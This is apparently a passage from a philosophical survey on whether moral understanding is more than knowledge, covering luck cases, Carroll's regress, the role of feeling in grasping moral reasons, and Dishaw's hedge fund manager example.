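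Sullivan (2018), in *Understanding*, argues more generally that the abilities involved in understanding are part of ordinary knowledge, not practical know-how. To learn from witnesses that his client's wife is having an affair, a good detective must be able to tell which witnesses are trustworthy and draw conclusions from what they say. Xingming Hu (2019) adds the example of a child who says that her toy car is moving because she pushed it. If she has no idea what would have happened had she not pushed it, she doesn't really know that the push is the cause. So even simple knowledge of a cause seems to require being able to answer some questions about what would have happened otherwise, the kind that critics of reductionism had treated as tests of understanding.

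Morita (2024), in *Irreducibility of Understanding-Why to Knowledge of Cause*, replies that Sullivan and Hu confuse the abilities a person uses to get knowledge with the abilities a person gains by understanding. Alice reads in a reliable chemistry textbook that ammonia is polar (one side of the molecule carries slightly more negative charge) because the molecule is shaped like a pyramid. She has used her ability to judge textbooks, but she may have no idea what would happen if the molecule were flat, or whether water, whose molecule is bent, is polar too. Hu's child can say what would have happened without the push because she already has the concept of a cause. That concept is enough to answer an easy question like hers, but not the harder questions about ammonia and water.

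Morita is right that judging a textbook and reasoning about molecules are different abilities, and this is a good answer to Sullivan. It threatens Riaz and Sliwa less, since they explain understanding by adding knowledge. They would say that Alice doesn't know how the shape makes the molecule polar. To block that reply, Morita supposes that the textbook explains this too. He also supposes that Bob reads the same pages with the same background knowledge and can answer the question about a flat molecule. Either Bob learned something from those pages that Alice didn't, as Sliwa would say, or they both know the same things and only Bob can use them.

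We can't use the dispute over know-how to choose between these descriptions. Ross (2018) points out in *Is understanding reducible?* that a philosopher can consistently hold both that understanding consists of abilities and that it is nothing more than knowledge, provided the abilities depend on what the person knows.

### Being right by luck

Another way to separate understanding from knowledge is to find someone who understands why something is so but, because of luck, doesn't know why. Hills offers two cases about school textbooks. In one, your history book is extremely inaccurate, but its author happened to be right that Stalin killed millions. In the other, your book is accurate, but you got it by chance from a set in which all the others were inaccurate. In both cases, you conclude that Stalin was evil because he killed millions. Hills thinks you understand why he was evil, since you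 have the right reason and can use it in similar cases, but you don't know why, because you were lucky.

She modelled the second case on an example by Duncan Pritchard. You find your house in flames and ask a fire officer what caused it. The officer tells you the truth, but several people nearby are wearing fire officers' uniforms for a fancy-dress party, and you could easily have asked one of them instead. Pritchard based his example on Jonathan Kvanvig's case of someone who can correctly answer any question about why the Comanche dominated the southern plains of North America for some two centuries. That person learned it all from good history books, but most of the history books she might have read were wrong.

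These cases involve two kinds of luck. Suppose you look at a rock shaped like a sheep and believe that there is a sheep in the field, and there is one, hidden behind the rock. Luck has come between your belief and the fact that makes it true. Now suppose you look at a real barn in an area where almost all the other "barns" are painted fronts. Nothing is wrong with the connection between your belief and the barn, but your surroundings are unfriendly, and you could easily have been wrong. The unreliable textbook is like the sheep, and the only good copy is like the barn, as are the fire officer and the Comanche. Philosophers disagree about what each kind of luck rules out:

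| | Luck between belief and fact | Luck in the surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| Hills and Kvanvig | understanding without knowledge | understanding without knowledge |
| Pritchard | neither | understanding without knowledge |
| Riaz | neither | both |

Riaz's verdict on the second kind has some support. John Hawthorne describes six children who each pick a book at random to look up the capital of Austria. Only one of the books is right. When he asks people which child knows the capital, they pick the one whose book said Vienna, rather than answering "none of them". Pritchard holds that knowledge has to be safe, meaning roughly that you wouldn't easily have formed a false belief in the same way. But Riaz points out that in a bad textbook you would have read something different, perhaps that Stalin saved humanity. It isn't clear why the risk of believing that should stop you from knowing that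 he was evil because he killed millions.

Riaz mainly objects that Hills changes her reading of the case halfway through. The case of the only good copy can be read in two ways, like the drawing that looks like a duck or a rabbit. You seem both to know and to understand if we concentrate on the accurate book in your hands, but to do neither if we concentrate on the pile of bad books. Riaz compares Hills's argument to claiming that the duck-rabbit is a duck without a beak, because Hills gets understanding without knowledge by judging understanding on the first reading and knowledge on the second.

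Riaz also tried versions of the unreliable-textbook case on her family and some friends. Most denied that the person in the story understood, and all thought it made no sense to say that someone understood but didn't know. The survey was small and informal, and everyone in it was a native speaker of Urdu, in which, as Riaz notes, the word *samajh* can mean either knowledge or understanding. Their answers may therefore reflect Urdu usage more than the nature of understanding. Sliwa cites better evidence from studies by Wilkenfeld, Plunkett and Lombrozo, who found no sign that people are more willing to credit a lucky person with understanding than with knowledge.

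Sliwa adds that it sounds contradictory to say that Jane understands why she ought to give to charity but doesn't know why. Hills says it is merely unusual to hear. Palmira suggests it sounds wrong because speakers mistakenly assume that knowing why and understanding why are the same. But then "Eleanor knows why eating meat is wrong but doesn't understand why" should sound just as bad, and it doesn't. Sliwa's explanation, that understanding requires knowledge and usually a good deal of it, accounts for both sentences.

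Ross gives a luck case that avoids Riaz's charge, because it only compares how well people understand. Annie, Brian and Carl all know that methane harms the environment and that supporting industries that harm the environment is wrong, but none of them knows that the meat industry produces methane. Annie then reads that it does in a reliable newspaper, and Brian reads the same thing on a conspiracy website. Both believe it, conclude that the meat industry is morally problematic, and can say why. Carl reads neither report. Because his source is unreliable, Brian doesn't know that the industry produces methane, but he seems to understand what is wrong with eating meat as well as Annie does and better than Carl.

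A reductionist might say that Brian's understanding improved because he does know that *if* the meat industry produces methane, then it harms the environment. But Carl knows that too. Ross's example is hard to answer, and it suggests that a true belief can add to someone's understanding without being knowledge.

None of this shows that understanding takes more than justified true belief. The pupil in Hills's cases believes the right explanation and has no reason to doubt the book. Someone could agree with Hills about both textbooks and conclude that understanding is just justified true belief about why something is so, without the protection from luck that knowledge needs. Brian's case makes it even harder to argue for an extra element, since his trust in the website was hardly justified. He and Annie also differ from Carl only in what they believe.

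### The Tortoise and the ladder

A better argument for an extra element comes from Lewis Carroll's short dialogue *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895). The Tortoise accepts two premises, A and B, from which a conclusion Z plainly follows, but he won't accept Z. Achilles gets him to accept a further premise, that if A and B are true then Z must be true, but he still won't accept Z. Achilles then gets him to accept that if all three premises are true then Z must be true, with the same result. Achilles can keep adding premises like this forever without getting the Tortoise to accept Z.

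Tom can do the same on Riaz's ladder. Suppose his adviser tells him that the stranger's pain is a reason to help because pain is bad for whoever has it, and that fear is bad in the same way. Tom believes all this, but when he meets the frightened boy, he doesn't see any reason to stay. The adviser adds that whenever something is bad for a person and Tom could relieve it, he has a reason to do so. Tom sincerely agrees, but still doesn't connect this with the boy. Explaining further would only give him another belief that he doesn't apply.

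Grimm, in *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes*, concludes that grasping isn't believing a proposition at all, drawing on a lesson that Paul Boghossian found in Carroll's dialogue. You can trust a calculator that 207 + 86 = 293, and trust a friend who says that this is necessarily true, without seeing for yourself that the sum couldn't be anything else. Grimm thinks that understanding why a house burned down similarly involves seeing how the fire depended on the faulty wiring, without which it wouldn't have happened. He still calls this knowledge, but what the person knows is a relation in the world, and beliefs about the relation come afterwards. He extends the idea beyond causes, for example to how St Francis's goodness depended on his benevolence. On this view, Tom would understand his reason to help if he saw how it depends on the stranger's pain.

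The other conclusion is that using beliefs is part of having them. If a man says that the ice is thin and then walks onto it, we doubt that he believes what he said. Perhaps Tom only believes that his adviser's sentences are true. Grimm too allows that a child who could only repeat the words "faulty wiring" might not believe that the wiring caused the fire.

We can't determine which of these is right from Carroll's regress alone, because it applies to every inference. Someone who knows that the last train has gone, and that she can't get home without a train, must also be able to infer that she can't get home, and a third belief about how the first two fit together wouldn't give her that ability. If the ability is part of ordinary knowledge, then understanding isn't more than knowledge just because it requires that ability.

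But people often have a belief and use it only some of the time. A woman may know that her neighbour is hard of hearing, ring his doorbell twice for that reason, and still feel snubbed when he doesn't answer her greeting in the street, though she certainly still believes he is hard of hearing. Two people can hold the same beliefs and differ in how widely they use them. Riaz's ladder doesn't capture that difference, because it grades people only by the explanations they know. Some reductionists have seen the problem. Ross reports that Christoph Kelp requires a person's knowledge to be well connected as well as extensive. Yet the connection can't just be another thing the person knows, or the regress starts again.

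The reductionists are probably right about most real people who seem to miss the point of a moral reason, since these people have usually been told one sentence and know little else about the matter. More information wouldn't help someone like the Tom who agrees to everything and still passes the boy by. A reductionist can say that he doesn't fully believe what he has been told, and Hills can say that he doesn't grasp it, but both would be describing the same failure to use what he has accepted.

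### Grasping as part of justification

So far this report has treated grasping as something a person may have or lack once their belief is justified. Schechter argues that, for hard moral questions, a person usually needs some grasp of the reasons to have a justified belief at all.

Suppose parents are deciding whether to send their child to a public or a private school, and they know all the relevant ordinary facts about the teaching, the other pupils and the effect on public finances. There are moral considerations on both sides. If they concluded from these facts that they should choose the public school, without picking out which facts matter morally or weighing them, their belief would seem unjustified even if it was true. Schechter compares this to leaping from a set of axioms to a difficult theorem with no idea of the proof. He holds that a belief about a difficult moral case is justified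 only if the person has some appreciation of the relevant moral considerations and how they bear on the case.

The principle has exceptions. Someone can be justified in believing a trustworthy adviser, or in relying on gut feelings that have usually been right. A person with good grounds for a mistaken view of what matters can also be justified. The appreciation can be incomplete or tacit, so a child who can't explain herself may have it. Judging matters of taste doesn't require it, since you only have to taste a durian to judge whether durians are delicious.

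Appreciation is different from the abilities on Hills's list. Schechter imagines someone who sees exactly why an act is wrong in one hard case but, because of a blind spot, can't apply this to similar cases. Her belief is still justified. He also imagines that the right answers about eating meat follow a simple pattern, for instance that it is wrong to eat exactly those animals with a certain physiological feature. Someone whose brain is hardwired to follow the pattern would get every case right with no idea why the feature matters. Like Tom with his ten thousand memorised answers, she would answer correctly without what normally produces correct answers. Schechter thinks her beliefs would be unjustified.

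Philosophers who think a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it will disagree about the hardwired judge. Schechter supports his principle mainly by saying that it seems evident when one thinks about cases, so they can reply that it doesn't seem evident to them. Still, the principle is plausible for the parents, who would be taking a wild leap if they couldn't say or even sense what favored either school.

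If Schechter is right, whether grasping is an addition to justified belief would depend on how the person came by the justification. People who work out a hard question themselves couldn't have the justified belief without some grasp of the considerations. Eleanor and Tom might, because they rely on testimony, which Schechter exempts.

Schechter leaves open whether appreciation is just a justified belief about the considerations. If it is, the parents could in principle have the belief without using it, as Tom does. Schechter partly guards against this by requiring the appreciation to play a role in reaching the conclusion.

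He limits the principle to difficult cases because some easy ones may not require appreciation. Perhaps a person can conclude directly from the fact that an act will obviously cause a great deal of suffering, when the alternatives won't, that this counts against it. Sara might then be justified in concluding from the stranger's pain that she should help, without first appreciating why pain matters.

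## Whether grasping requires feeling or motivation

Tom can agree with every explanation his adviser gives him and still walk past the frightened boy. More knowledge might help him, or practice in using what he knows, but his trouble may not be intellectual. Perhaps he feels nothing when he sees someone in distress, or doesn't care. Philosophers who think feeling is essential to grasping moral reasons are usually called sentimentalists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Sentimentalism* distinguishes several views with this name. On the view relevant here, suitable emotional responses play a central role in justifying or understanding moral claims. A person can accept this without believing that feelings make acts right or wrong.

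### Bringing a fact into consciousness

Bourget (2015), in *The Role of Consciousness in Grasping and Understanding*, discusses Jane, who had smoked for over fifteen years and knew all about the dangers. She gave up for good after a colleague who also smoked got lung cancer. Bourget argues that she learned nothing that should have changed her mind, because she already knew that some of the smokers around her would probably get the disease. He thinks she came to grasp a danger that she had previously only believed in.

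Jane could easily have thought "smoking is bad for me" while lighting a cigarette, so grasping must take more than bringing a belief to mind. Bourget proposes that a person grasps a proposition P at a given moment when they have a conscious experience with P as its content, where "conscious" means that there is something it is like to have the experience. Someone who is asleep can still grasp P in the sense of being disposed to have such experiences when they are needed. The "aha!" feeling that often comes with understanding is different from grasping, since people also have it when they are wrong.

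Bourget's other examples have little to do with morality. A child can learn that the sun has about 1.3 million times the volume of the earth, but the fact sinks in only when she pictures a basketball next to an apple seed. Other facts never sink in, such as the sun's volume of about 1.412 × 10¹⁸ cubic kilometres. You can infer from this figure that the sun is bigger than your house and would not work as a tennis ball, yet Bourget says nothing running through your mind would be different if the exponent were 19. He concludes that someone can be good at drawing inferences from a proposition and still not grasp it.

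That challenges Hills, whose six abilities are mostly abilities to infer and explain. Bourget adds a mathematical objection to theories of this type. Suppose the extent to which you grasp P is the share of P's consequences that you can infer. Every proposition has infinitely many consequences, and a brain can draw only finitely many of them. The share therefore approaches zero as more consequences are counted, so nobody would grasp anything. But Hills requires only success in similar cases, not a share of all the consequences.

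His stronger argument is that Jane seems to have started acting on her belief *because* she grasped it. This explanation would be circular if grasping a belief were only being disposed to reason and act on it. I think it could still be informative, though, since "he solved the equation because he knows algebra" is a thin explanation of the same type and is informative.

Perhaps Jane was simply frightened. Bourget accepts that an emotion can change someone's behaviour without improving their grasp, but he doesn't think this usually happens. Photographs of a few hungry people raise more money than statistics about millions, although the statistics describe far more suffering. He argues that donors' sympathy can't be the whole explanation, because we also need to explain why the photographs produce sympathy and the statistics don't. He finds it implausible that people are so inconsistent, and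 prefers to say that they never take in the statistics. It doesn't seem very implausible to me that people care more about someone whose face they can see.

Bourget's later paper *A Phenomenal Theory of Grasping and Understanding* applies the theory to a moral case. A kind woman who loves animals knows exactly how slaughterhouses work and can explain it, but she regularly buys meat. Then she visits a slaughterhouse, sees the cows suffer and becomes a vegetarian. Seeing the cows caused her to change, and Bourget thinks her feelings also became part of what she grasps. Her misery on the cows' behalf is something like their own. When she later thinks "I don't want this", her memory of the feeling supplies the meaning of "this".

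The suggestion mainly concerns her grasp of the fact that the animals suffer, not her grasp of that fact as a reason to stop eating meat. A sadist might feel the cows' misery just as vividly and enjoy it. Bourget recognises a further step. He says that her experience of the suffering probably caused her to experience eating meat as wrong, and that this second experience changed her behaviour, but he has no detailed explanation of why the first leads to the second. His theory may explain how someone grasps a fact, but it doesn't yet explain how they grasp it as a reason for or against an act.

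### Experiencing an act as wrong

*The Role of Affect in Moral Grasp and Understanding* tries to close this gap by attributing moral content to emotions. If I feel guilty about a lie, my guilt presents the lie to me as wrong. On this account, a person fully grasps that a particular act was wrong when they have an appropriate emotional experience of its wrongness. The emotion must fit the act and have the right strength. A victim of a gross racist injustice who feels only slightly frustrated doesn't fully grasp what was done to her.

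Nobody could feel something about every lie, so the paper gives a different account of grasping general principles. It holds that someone grasps that lying is wrong if they are disposed to respond suitably to the lies they come across. For example, they would be angry to discover that their spouse was hiding an affair, but delighted to find that a supposed trip to the shops was really a surprise night at the opera.

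The paper's argument against Hills starts from her example of Mary, a vegetarian who understands why eating meat is wrong even when she is asleep. While asleep, Mary has the six abilities, but her understanding isn't active. When she sits and reflects that eating meat is wrong, her understanding seems active, though she may not be explaining or inferring anything. The paper concludes that the abilities are signs of grasping, not grasping itself. I don't think Hills has to accept this. A swimmer who sits on the bank thinking about swimming isn't using her know-how either, and it may still be just an ability to swim. Hills can say that Mary is thinking about something she understands, and that understanding is always a standing ability.

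The paper also points out that most people know the Holocaust was atrocious but feel that they can't comprehend how atrocious it was. If comprehending this requires emotion of the right strength, they can't do it because no human being can feel that strongly. But on Hills's account it should be easy to understand, since anyone who knows the facts can explain why the Holocaust was atrocious. This is a good point about the scale of the suffering, which we may be no more able to take in than the volume of the sun. But people who can't take in the scale don't seem to be missing the reason *why* the Holocaust was wrong.

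Requiring a feeling of the right strength also gives odd results. An emergency nurse who has treated thousands of injured people may feel very little at the sight of another, while a trainee on her first day is overwhelmed. It would be strange to conclude that the trainee better grasps why they should help.

### Being moved

Nathan Robert Howard (2018) argues that what people call moral understanding is at least partly non-cognitive, meaning it includes a state such as a desire. Like Hills, he wants to explain why acting on moral testimony seems to lack moral worth. He thinks this looks puzzling only because philosophers assume that anyone who knows that a fact gives them a moral reason to act is thereby in a position to act for that reason. Howard rejects this assumption, though Jones and Schroeter hold something close to it.

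He supports his rejection with cases about belief. Suppose that, like Grimm's student, you know on a logician's word that line 6 of a proof supports line 7 but can't see how. Your belief in line 7 rests on the logician's word, not on line 6. If a person can know that something is a reason to believe a claim but be unable to believe it for that reason, the same could be true of reasons to act.

Howard explains what is missing in the case of action by drawing on Donald Davidson, who held that a person's reason for acting consists of a belief and a favourable attitude, such as a desire. Howard sketches a similar account of normative reasons, on which acting for a moral reason requires the right attitude. A version of Tom might believe that the stranger's pain is a reason to help but care only about following good advice. The account would explain why he would then be helping because the adviser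 said so, and not because of the pain.

Howard's argument depends heavily on the claim that the missing state is a desire or something like one, and the cases about belief don't support that claim. If you can't see how line 7 follows from line 6, you need to see the connection, and wanting something won't help you do that. If the comparison between belief and action holds, Tom may also need to see a connection, as Hills and Grimm would say. Howard also accepts that "understanding" may be the wrong name for the state he describes, and he finds the linguistic arguments for reductionism about understanding itself compelling. He could therefore agree with Sliwa that understanding is knowledge and still hold that people need more than understanding to act for moral reasons.

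Laura Callahan (2018) broadens the notion of moral understanding to include "fitting affective/motivational responses" as well as belief (quoted in *The Role of Affect in Moral Grasp and Understanding*). In *Moral Testimony and Re-Conceived Understanding*, Slome (2021) reports and disputes Callahan's argument that this broader account explains the trouble with moral deference better than more traditional accounts of understanding do.

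Suppose Eleanor learns to apply Mary's explanation to caged hens and wild deer, so that she passes all of Hills's tests, but she still isn't moved by the suffering of animals. Callahan's view needs the premise that Eleanor's understanding is incomplete. If it is, we can see why deferring about ethics seems worse than deferring about chemistry, since understanding chemistry doesn't require being moved by it. Testimony may also pass on an explanation more easily than it passes on concern. But Mary could have reached her conclusion by careful reasoning and felt nothing, so a lack of feeling can't be what distinguishes people who defer from people who don't.

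The premise is doubtful. A woman with severe depression might see exactly why visiting a lonely friend would help, and be able to explain this to anyone, yet be unable to make herself want to go. Most people would say that she understands why she should visit and that her illness keeps her from being moved. Callahan might answer that the woman understands less fully than she did before her illness, or that her guilt about staying at home shows she isn't entirely unmoved. The second answer is better, but if a little guilt is enough, being moved to act isn't part of understanding.

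### "Wrong" and "red"

The philosopher Raffaele Rodogno argues that people need moral emotions even to have the concept *morally wrong*, which he compares with the concept *red*. In his example, described in Semler's *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (2025), a blind woman has a device that identifies the frequency of light from everything she touches. She can make most of the inferences about colour that sighted people make. But Rodogno says she can't grasp the connections between colours and states such as calmness or tiredness, because those connections depend on how colours look. He thinks someone without moral emotions would similarly miss part of what "wrong" means.

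Unlike Dora with her pain detector, the blind woman can do a great deal with her readings.

Frank Jackson's thought experiment about another Mary, a colour scientist, helps test the comparison. She has spent her life in a black-and-white room and knows all the physical facts about colour. When she first sees something red, she seems to gain something. Philosophers mostly argue over whether she learns a new fact, which would mean that the physical facts weren't all the facts.

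Semler first replies that Rodogno sets the bar for having a concept too high. People who disagree about Mary mostly assume that she had the concept of red in her room, and the blind woman can surely have it too. Bourget agrees that people who have never seen colours can think about them. Someone with no colour vision who asks for a red shirt does want a red one.

But Mary also lacked something. Some philosophers deny that she learns a new fact when she leaves the room. Bourget reports that, on their leading account, she gains a new way of thinking about red, using a concept that depends on having seen it. So she may already have had one concept of red and acquired another when she left. Rodogno could say that understanding wrongness takes a concept of the second type, but he would then have to give up the stronger claim that an unfeeling person can't have the concept of wrongness at all.

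Semler's second reply is that people can learn the relevant inferences without the feelings. The blind woman can find out that blue calms people, and even learn which brain processes are responsible. She might guess that red suggests anger because blood and fire are red. This seems right, and it shows that someone can learn many of the connections Rodogno has in mind without ever having felt them. But the blind woman would have to learn them one by one, while a sighted person can notice a new one just by looking.

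Finally, Semler imagines a philosophical zombie, a being that functions exactly like a human but has no conscious experience. It would use the word "wrong" just as we do, and it could explain why it had acted wrongly and offer to compensate its victim. This is a strong reply to Rodogno, who ties having a concept to being able to use it correctly. The example doesn't count against Bourget, because on his theory the zombie could say all the right things and grasp none of them.

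The comparison with colour works better for *pain* than for *wrong*, because wrongness doesn't obviously feel like anything, while how pain feels is a large part of why it is bad. Carissa Véliz proposes that a moral agent needn't have felt every kind of pain but must have some sense of what pleasure and pain are. Semler replies that people constantly understand what they haven't felt. Nobody knows what it is like to be a suffering octopus, yet we understand why harming one is wrong. Similarly, ordinary sadness doesn't teach someone what depression is like.

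Semler admits that these examples don't settle the matter, because everyone in them has felt something. We may understand the octopus because we have been in pain ourselves and assume that its suffering is bad in a similar way. Semler asks why knowing *that* pain is bad shouldn't be enough. A possible answer is that someone who had never felt anything unpleasant might know that the stranger's pain is a reason to help, and that this is because pain is bad, without knowing what is so bad about it. Their explanation would have a gap, but the gap needn't affect what they do. Lidal Dror, whom Semler quotes on a related question about oppression, says that what matters is that someone was hurt, and perhaps how much, and not exactly how it felt. The gap also wouldn't extend to all of morality, since someone could understand why promises matter without ever having felt pain.

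### Psychopathy and autism

Real people might provide better evidence than imagined zombies. Jeanette Kennett argued in 2002 that empathy isn't necessary for moral agency because autistic people lack it but can deliberate and make moral judgements. Elisa Aaltola replied in 2014 that "empathy" covers two abilities, representing what another person thinks or feels (cognitive empathy) and sharing the feeling (affective empathy). According to research that Semler cites, people with psychopathy tend to be high in cognitive empathy and low in affective empathy, while autistic people tend to show the reverse pattern. Aaltola concludes that moral agency requires affective empathy.

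If the psychological findings are right, they undermine Kennett's argument, because the autistic people in her example do share other people's feelings. They also show that being able to tell what others feel doesn't guarantee good behaviour. But the findings describe tendencies in groups, so they don't establish what any one autistic person can feel or understand, and they measure empathy rather than moral understanding.

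Aaltola's conclusion requires two further claims. The first is that people with psychopathy fail to grasp moral reasons rather than merely ignore them. Semler cites Jana Schaich Borg and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong for the possibility that people with psychopathy understand and correctly apply moral concepts but choose to act otherwise or lack the motivation to comply. A hedge fund manager who raises the price of a medicine, knowing that this is wrong, needn't have a psychological disorder. The second claim is that any failure to grasp moral reasons comes from a lack of affective empathy. Paul Litton has pointed to a wide range of problems that people with psychopathy have in governing themselves rationally, which could also explain why they respond badly to reasons.

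Even if both steps were sound, the evidence would concern only one sort of feeling. People with psychopathy still feel pleasure, pain and anger, so studying them can't show whether someone who had never felt anything could grasp a moral reason. Semler notes that no known being has cognitive empathy without any affective empathy.

### Part of grasping, a cause of it or a sign of it

The cases of Jane, the slaughterhouse visitor and the people in these studies don't settle how feeling is related to grasping. The visitor's misery might be part of her grasp, or it might have caused a grasp that could exist without it. Someone else might understand first and feel miserable as a result, and then the misery would only be a sign of that understanding.

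To show that feeling is part of grasping, a sentimentalist needs a case in which two people differ only in what they feel and one of them clearly grasps less. The two would have to share all their beliefs, apply them equally well, and pay equal attention to the matter. Bourget's moral cases don't meet this standard. The slaughterhouse visitor came away with new feelings, but also with vivid memories that made the animals hard to forget when she next went shopping. His example of the sun comes closer, because the child could already reason well about the sun's size before she saw the picture, but it is much better evidence about grasping sizes than about grasping reasons.

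Bourget might not accept the demand for such a pair. He treats grasping as a natural kind, like a chemical substance, and thinks we discover its nature by studying real examples rather than imagining remote ones. The test is then whether conscious experience explains the difference in every ordinary case where someone finally "gets it". He therefore includes a philosophy student who finally sees why an abstract claim is true, and argues that she gets there by consciously working through the sentences. But he allows that similar processing might in principle happen unconsciously. If it could, and the student would see the logical connection just as well, then consciousness would be how humans grasp such claims rather than what grasping them consists in.

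The causal view would gain support from people who keep their grasp of a moral reason after they have lost the feeling. Suppose the visitor's memories fade over twenty years, until she can no longer feel any misery about the cows. If she can still explain what is wrong with slaughterhouses, and notices the same wrong in a report about fish farms, she needed the feeling only at the start. This fits Sliwa's view that emotional experience is one of several ways to learn what makes an act wrong. The sentimentalist can reply that the visitor would still be upset if she went back. To answer this, we would need someone who had lost that disposition too and still judged new cases as well as before. The experienced nurse may be close to an example.

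Feeling would be only a sign of understanding if it reliably came after understanding and contributed nothing to it. An experiment could test this by dulling people's emotions before they thought about an unfamiliar moral problem. If they identified and explained the relevant reasons as well as other people did, feeling wouldn't be needed even as a cause of understanding, at least for problems of that kind. If they did worse, that would suggest that emotion helps people notice or weigh reasons, but not that it is part of grasping them, since something can help produce understanding without being part of it.

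## Understanding why an act is wrong and understanding what to do about it

Hills, Riaz and Sliwa disagree about what sort of state grasping is, but they largely agree that what people grasp is the explanation of a moral fact, such as why eating meat is wrong. Dishaw thinks this leaves out something more basic, which he calls normative understanding. People with moral understanding often understand how a consideration bears on what to do, and in those cases they understand the reason relation itself. He argues for this with the example of a man who can explain perfectly well why an act is wrong but doesn't count that against doing it, and with examples of people who reach the wrong verdict but still see what matters.

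### The hedge fund manager

A hedge fund manager is thinking of buying the rights to a medicine that many people desperately need and raising its price to make a huge profit. He agrees that this would be wrong, and he can explain why in the terms of Scanlon's moral theory. He couldn't justify the price to people who could no longer afford the medicine, because they could reasonably reject any principle that let someone profit in a way that harms their health. He would pass Hills's tests, since he can explain this in his own words and work out whether a slightly different scheme would also be wrong. But he doesn't see why he should have to justify himself to anyone. He believes he should do whatever makes the most money, so he concludes that he should raise the price, and he does.

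A person can believe without contradiction that an act is wrong and that he should do it. The "should" here is the one people use in settling on a plan, as in "We should order Thai food tonight", and it concerns what the reasons favour overall. The manager misjudges what they favour because he disregards a weighty reason. Dishaw concludes that the manager's moral understanding is poor even though his explanation is faultless.

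Dishaw argues that the manager's failing is at least partly cognitive, whatever else is wrong with his motives. He imagines a second manager who infers from the wrongness of the price rise that he shouldn't go ahead, but does so anyway, either because he can't resist the money or because he is going through a devastating break-up and wants to do exactly what he believes he shouldn't. The original manager never reaches that conclusion, so the two differ in what they believe, and the original manager's problem can't be only that he understands everything and doesn't care. Howard and Callahan use similar cases to argue instead that moral understanding includes motivation.

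The comparison shows that the original manager lacks a belief, but a defender of the usual account can say that he therefore doesn't understand why he shouldn't raise the price, because he doesn't believe that he shouldn't. Hills restricts moral understanding to explanations of explicitly moral claims, and Dishaw says that a claim about what someone should do overall isn't explicitly moral. Hills could drop that restriction with little change to the rest of the account. The case therefore refutes only the narrow view that moral understanding is always about why acts are right or wrong.

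### Whether wrongness is itself a reason

Dishaw assumes that an act's wrongness is a reason not to do it, which some philosophers deny. *Wrongness and reasons* (2010) reports Jonathan Dancy's argument that "this is wrong" can be a verdict on all the reasons for and against an act. If the verdict were a further reason, it would not have been weighed with the others, so the verdict would not have taken every reason into account. The paper replies that something can be a reason even if it could never change the balance of reasons.

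Others think it is redundant to count an act's wrongness as a reason against it once we have counted whatever makes it wrong. *We Can Have Our Buck and Pass It, Too* (2019), which discusses the parallel argument about rightness, replies that this reasoning would rule out far too many reasons. For example, it would seem to imply that a soup's being poisonous is no reason to leave it once we have counted the arsenic in it.

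Darwall (2010), in *But It Would Be Wrong*, argues that an act's wrongness gives us a reason not to do it beyond those given by the features that make it wrong. He thinks moral obligations are demands that people legitimately make of one another, so someone who acts wrongly also disrespects other people's authority to make those demands. *Compunction, Buck-Passing, and Moral Reasons*, a reply to Darwall, holds that the features that make the act wrong could supply this kind of reason by themselves.

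The case of the manager doesn't depend on whether Dancy is right. If Dancy is right, someone who was horrified that patients would go without their medicine would miss nothing by giving no extra weight to the wrongness of that. But the manager gives no weight even to the patients' health, though he knows that the harm to them makes the price rise wrong.

### Whether the manager knows what wrongness is

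A better objection is that the manager doesn't understand why the price rise is wrong, because he doesn't understand what wrongness is. Wrongness, arguably by its nature, gives people a reason not to act. If understanding why something has a property requires understanding the property, the usual account can say that he lacks the explanation.

Dishaw replies that this requirement is too strong. Suppose Noor thinks that "bachelor" means a man who is either unmarried or hasn't spoken to his spouse for over a month. She is wrong about what a bachelor is. But she knows that her brother is unmarried because he is selfish and bad-tempered and plays video games all day, so she understands why he is a bachelor.

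Dishaw's other example shows that such a mistake matters only when it concerns a fact that is part of the explanation. Alice doesn't know that ophthalmologists are doctors. She can still understand why Zoe became one if Zoe did it because the job pays well and helps people, provided Alice knows these things about the job. But she can't understand Zoe's choice if Zoe made it for the prestige of being a doctor. Dishaw thinks the manager is like Alice in the first case, because the reason that wrongness provides can't be what makes the act wrong.

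These examples refute the general requirement, but they don't show that the manager's explanation is as good as Dishaw says. Noor is wrong about a few silent husbands, and her brother isn't one of them, whereas the manager's mistake applies to every wrong act. Dishaw points out that the manager still thinks of wrongness as a matter of being unjustifiable to others, so he is plausibly thinking about the right property. But he may be able to think about wrongness without understanding it very well.

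Explaining why an act is wrong is also more closely connected to seeing reasons against it than the ophthalmologist example suggests. Väyrynen (2019), in *Normative Explanation and Justification*, argues that a complete explanation of a normative fact must identify features that go some way towards justifying a response. If nothing about helping a homeless shelter helped to justify promoting or commending it, it would be hard to see why anyone should call it good. Similarly, whatever makes the price rise wrong must help to justify some response, such as refusing to raise the price or resenting those who do. Nothing about Zoe's pay depends in this way on whether ophthalmologists are doctors.

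But Väyrynen's condition limits which facts can explain wrongness, and the manager cites the right ones. It doesn't require a person to think anything in particular about those facts. Väyrynen also mentions Dancy's view that favouring an act and making it right are different relations. This supports Dishaw, since someone might recognise one relation and miss the other.

The manager may even recognise some of the responses that the harm justifies. If he understands why patients could *reasonably* reject his principle, he presumably sees that the harm gives them a reason to object. He doesn't see that it also gives him a reason to stop. A fact is a reason for a particular person to do a particular thing, so he can recognise the patients' reason and miss his own without contradicting himself. This makes Dishaw's description of him more believable. But it also means that he can't explain why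 the act is wrong without some understanding of reasons, so the two kinds of understanding are less independent than Dishaw claims.

*Becoming One's Own Moral Compass* suggests a compromise. It holds that full moral understanding requires understanding both why something is so and the moral property in the case at hand, and that someone can have either without the other. The manager would then understand why the price rise is wrong without fully understanding its wrongness. This is close to Dishaw's diagnosis, if understanding wrongness includes seeing that it gives reasons. The compromise is less helpful for people who are mistaken about which act is wrong.

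### Anna and Sartre's student

Anna is a journalist about to leave for a dangerous region. If she tells her family where she is going, her parents will lie awake worrying. If she doesn't, she will have to lie to them. She thinks it over carefully and decides it is right to lie. Suppose she is wrong and ought to tell them the truth.

Dishaw, who takes the example from Sliwa, argues that the usual account underrates Anna's understanding. Nobody can understand why Brazil won the 1986 World Cup, even partially, because Argentina won it. Likewise, Anna can't understand why lying is the right thing to do, because it isn't, or why telling the truth is, because she doesn't believe that it is. But she correctly counts her parents' worry against telling them and the dishonesty against lying, so she seems to understand her situation fairly well.

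Dishaw argues that Anna understands more than a general fact, such as why it is usually wrong to cause people distress. Xavier, a photojournalist on the same team, understands that too, but he is so excited about the trip, or so resentful of his overprotective upbringing, that his family's worry has no effect on his decision. Anna understands something about this particular choice that he misses.

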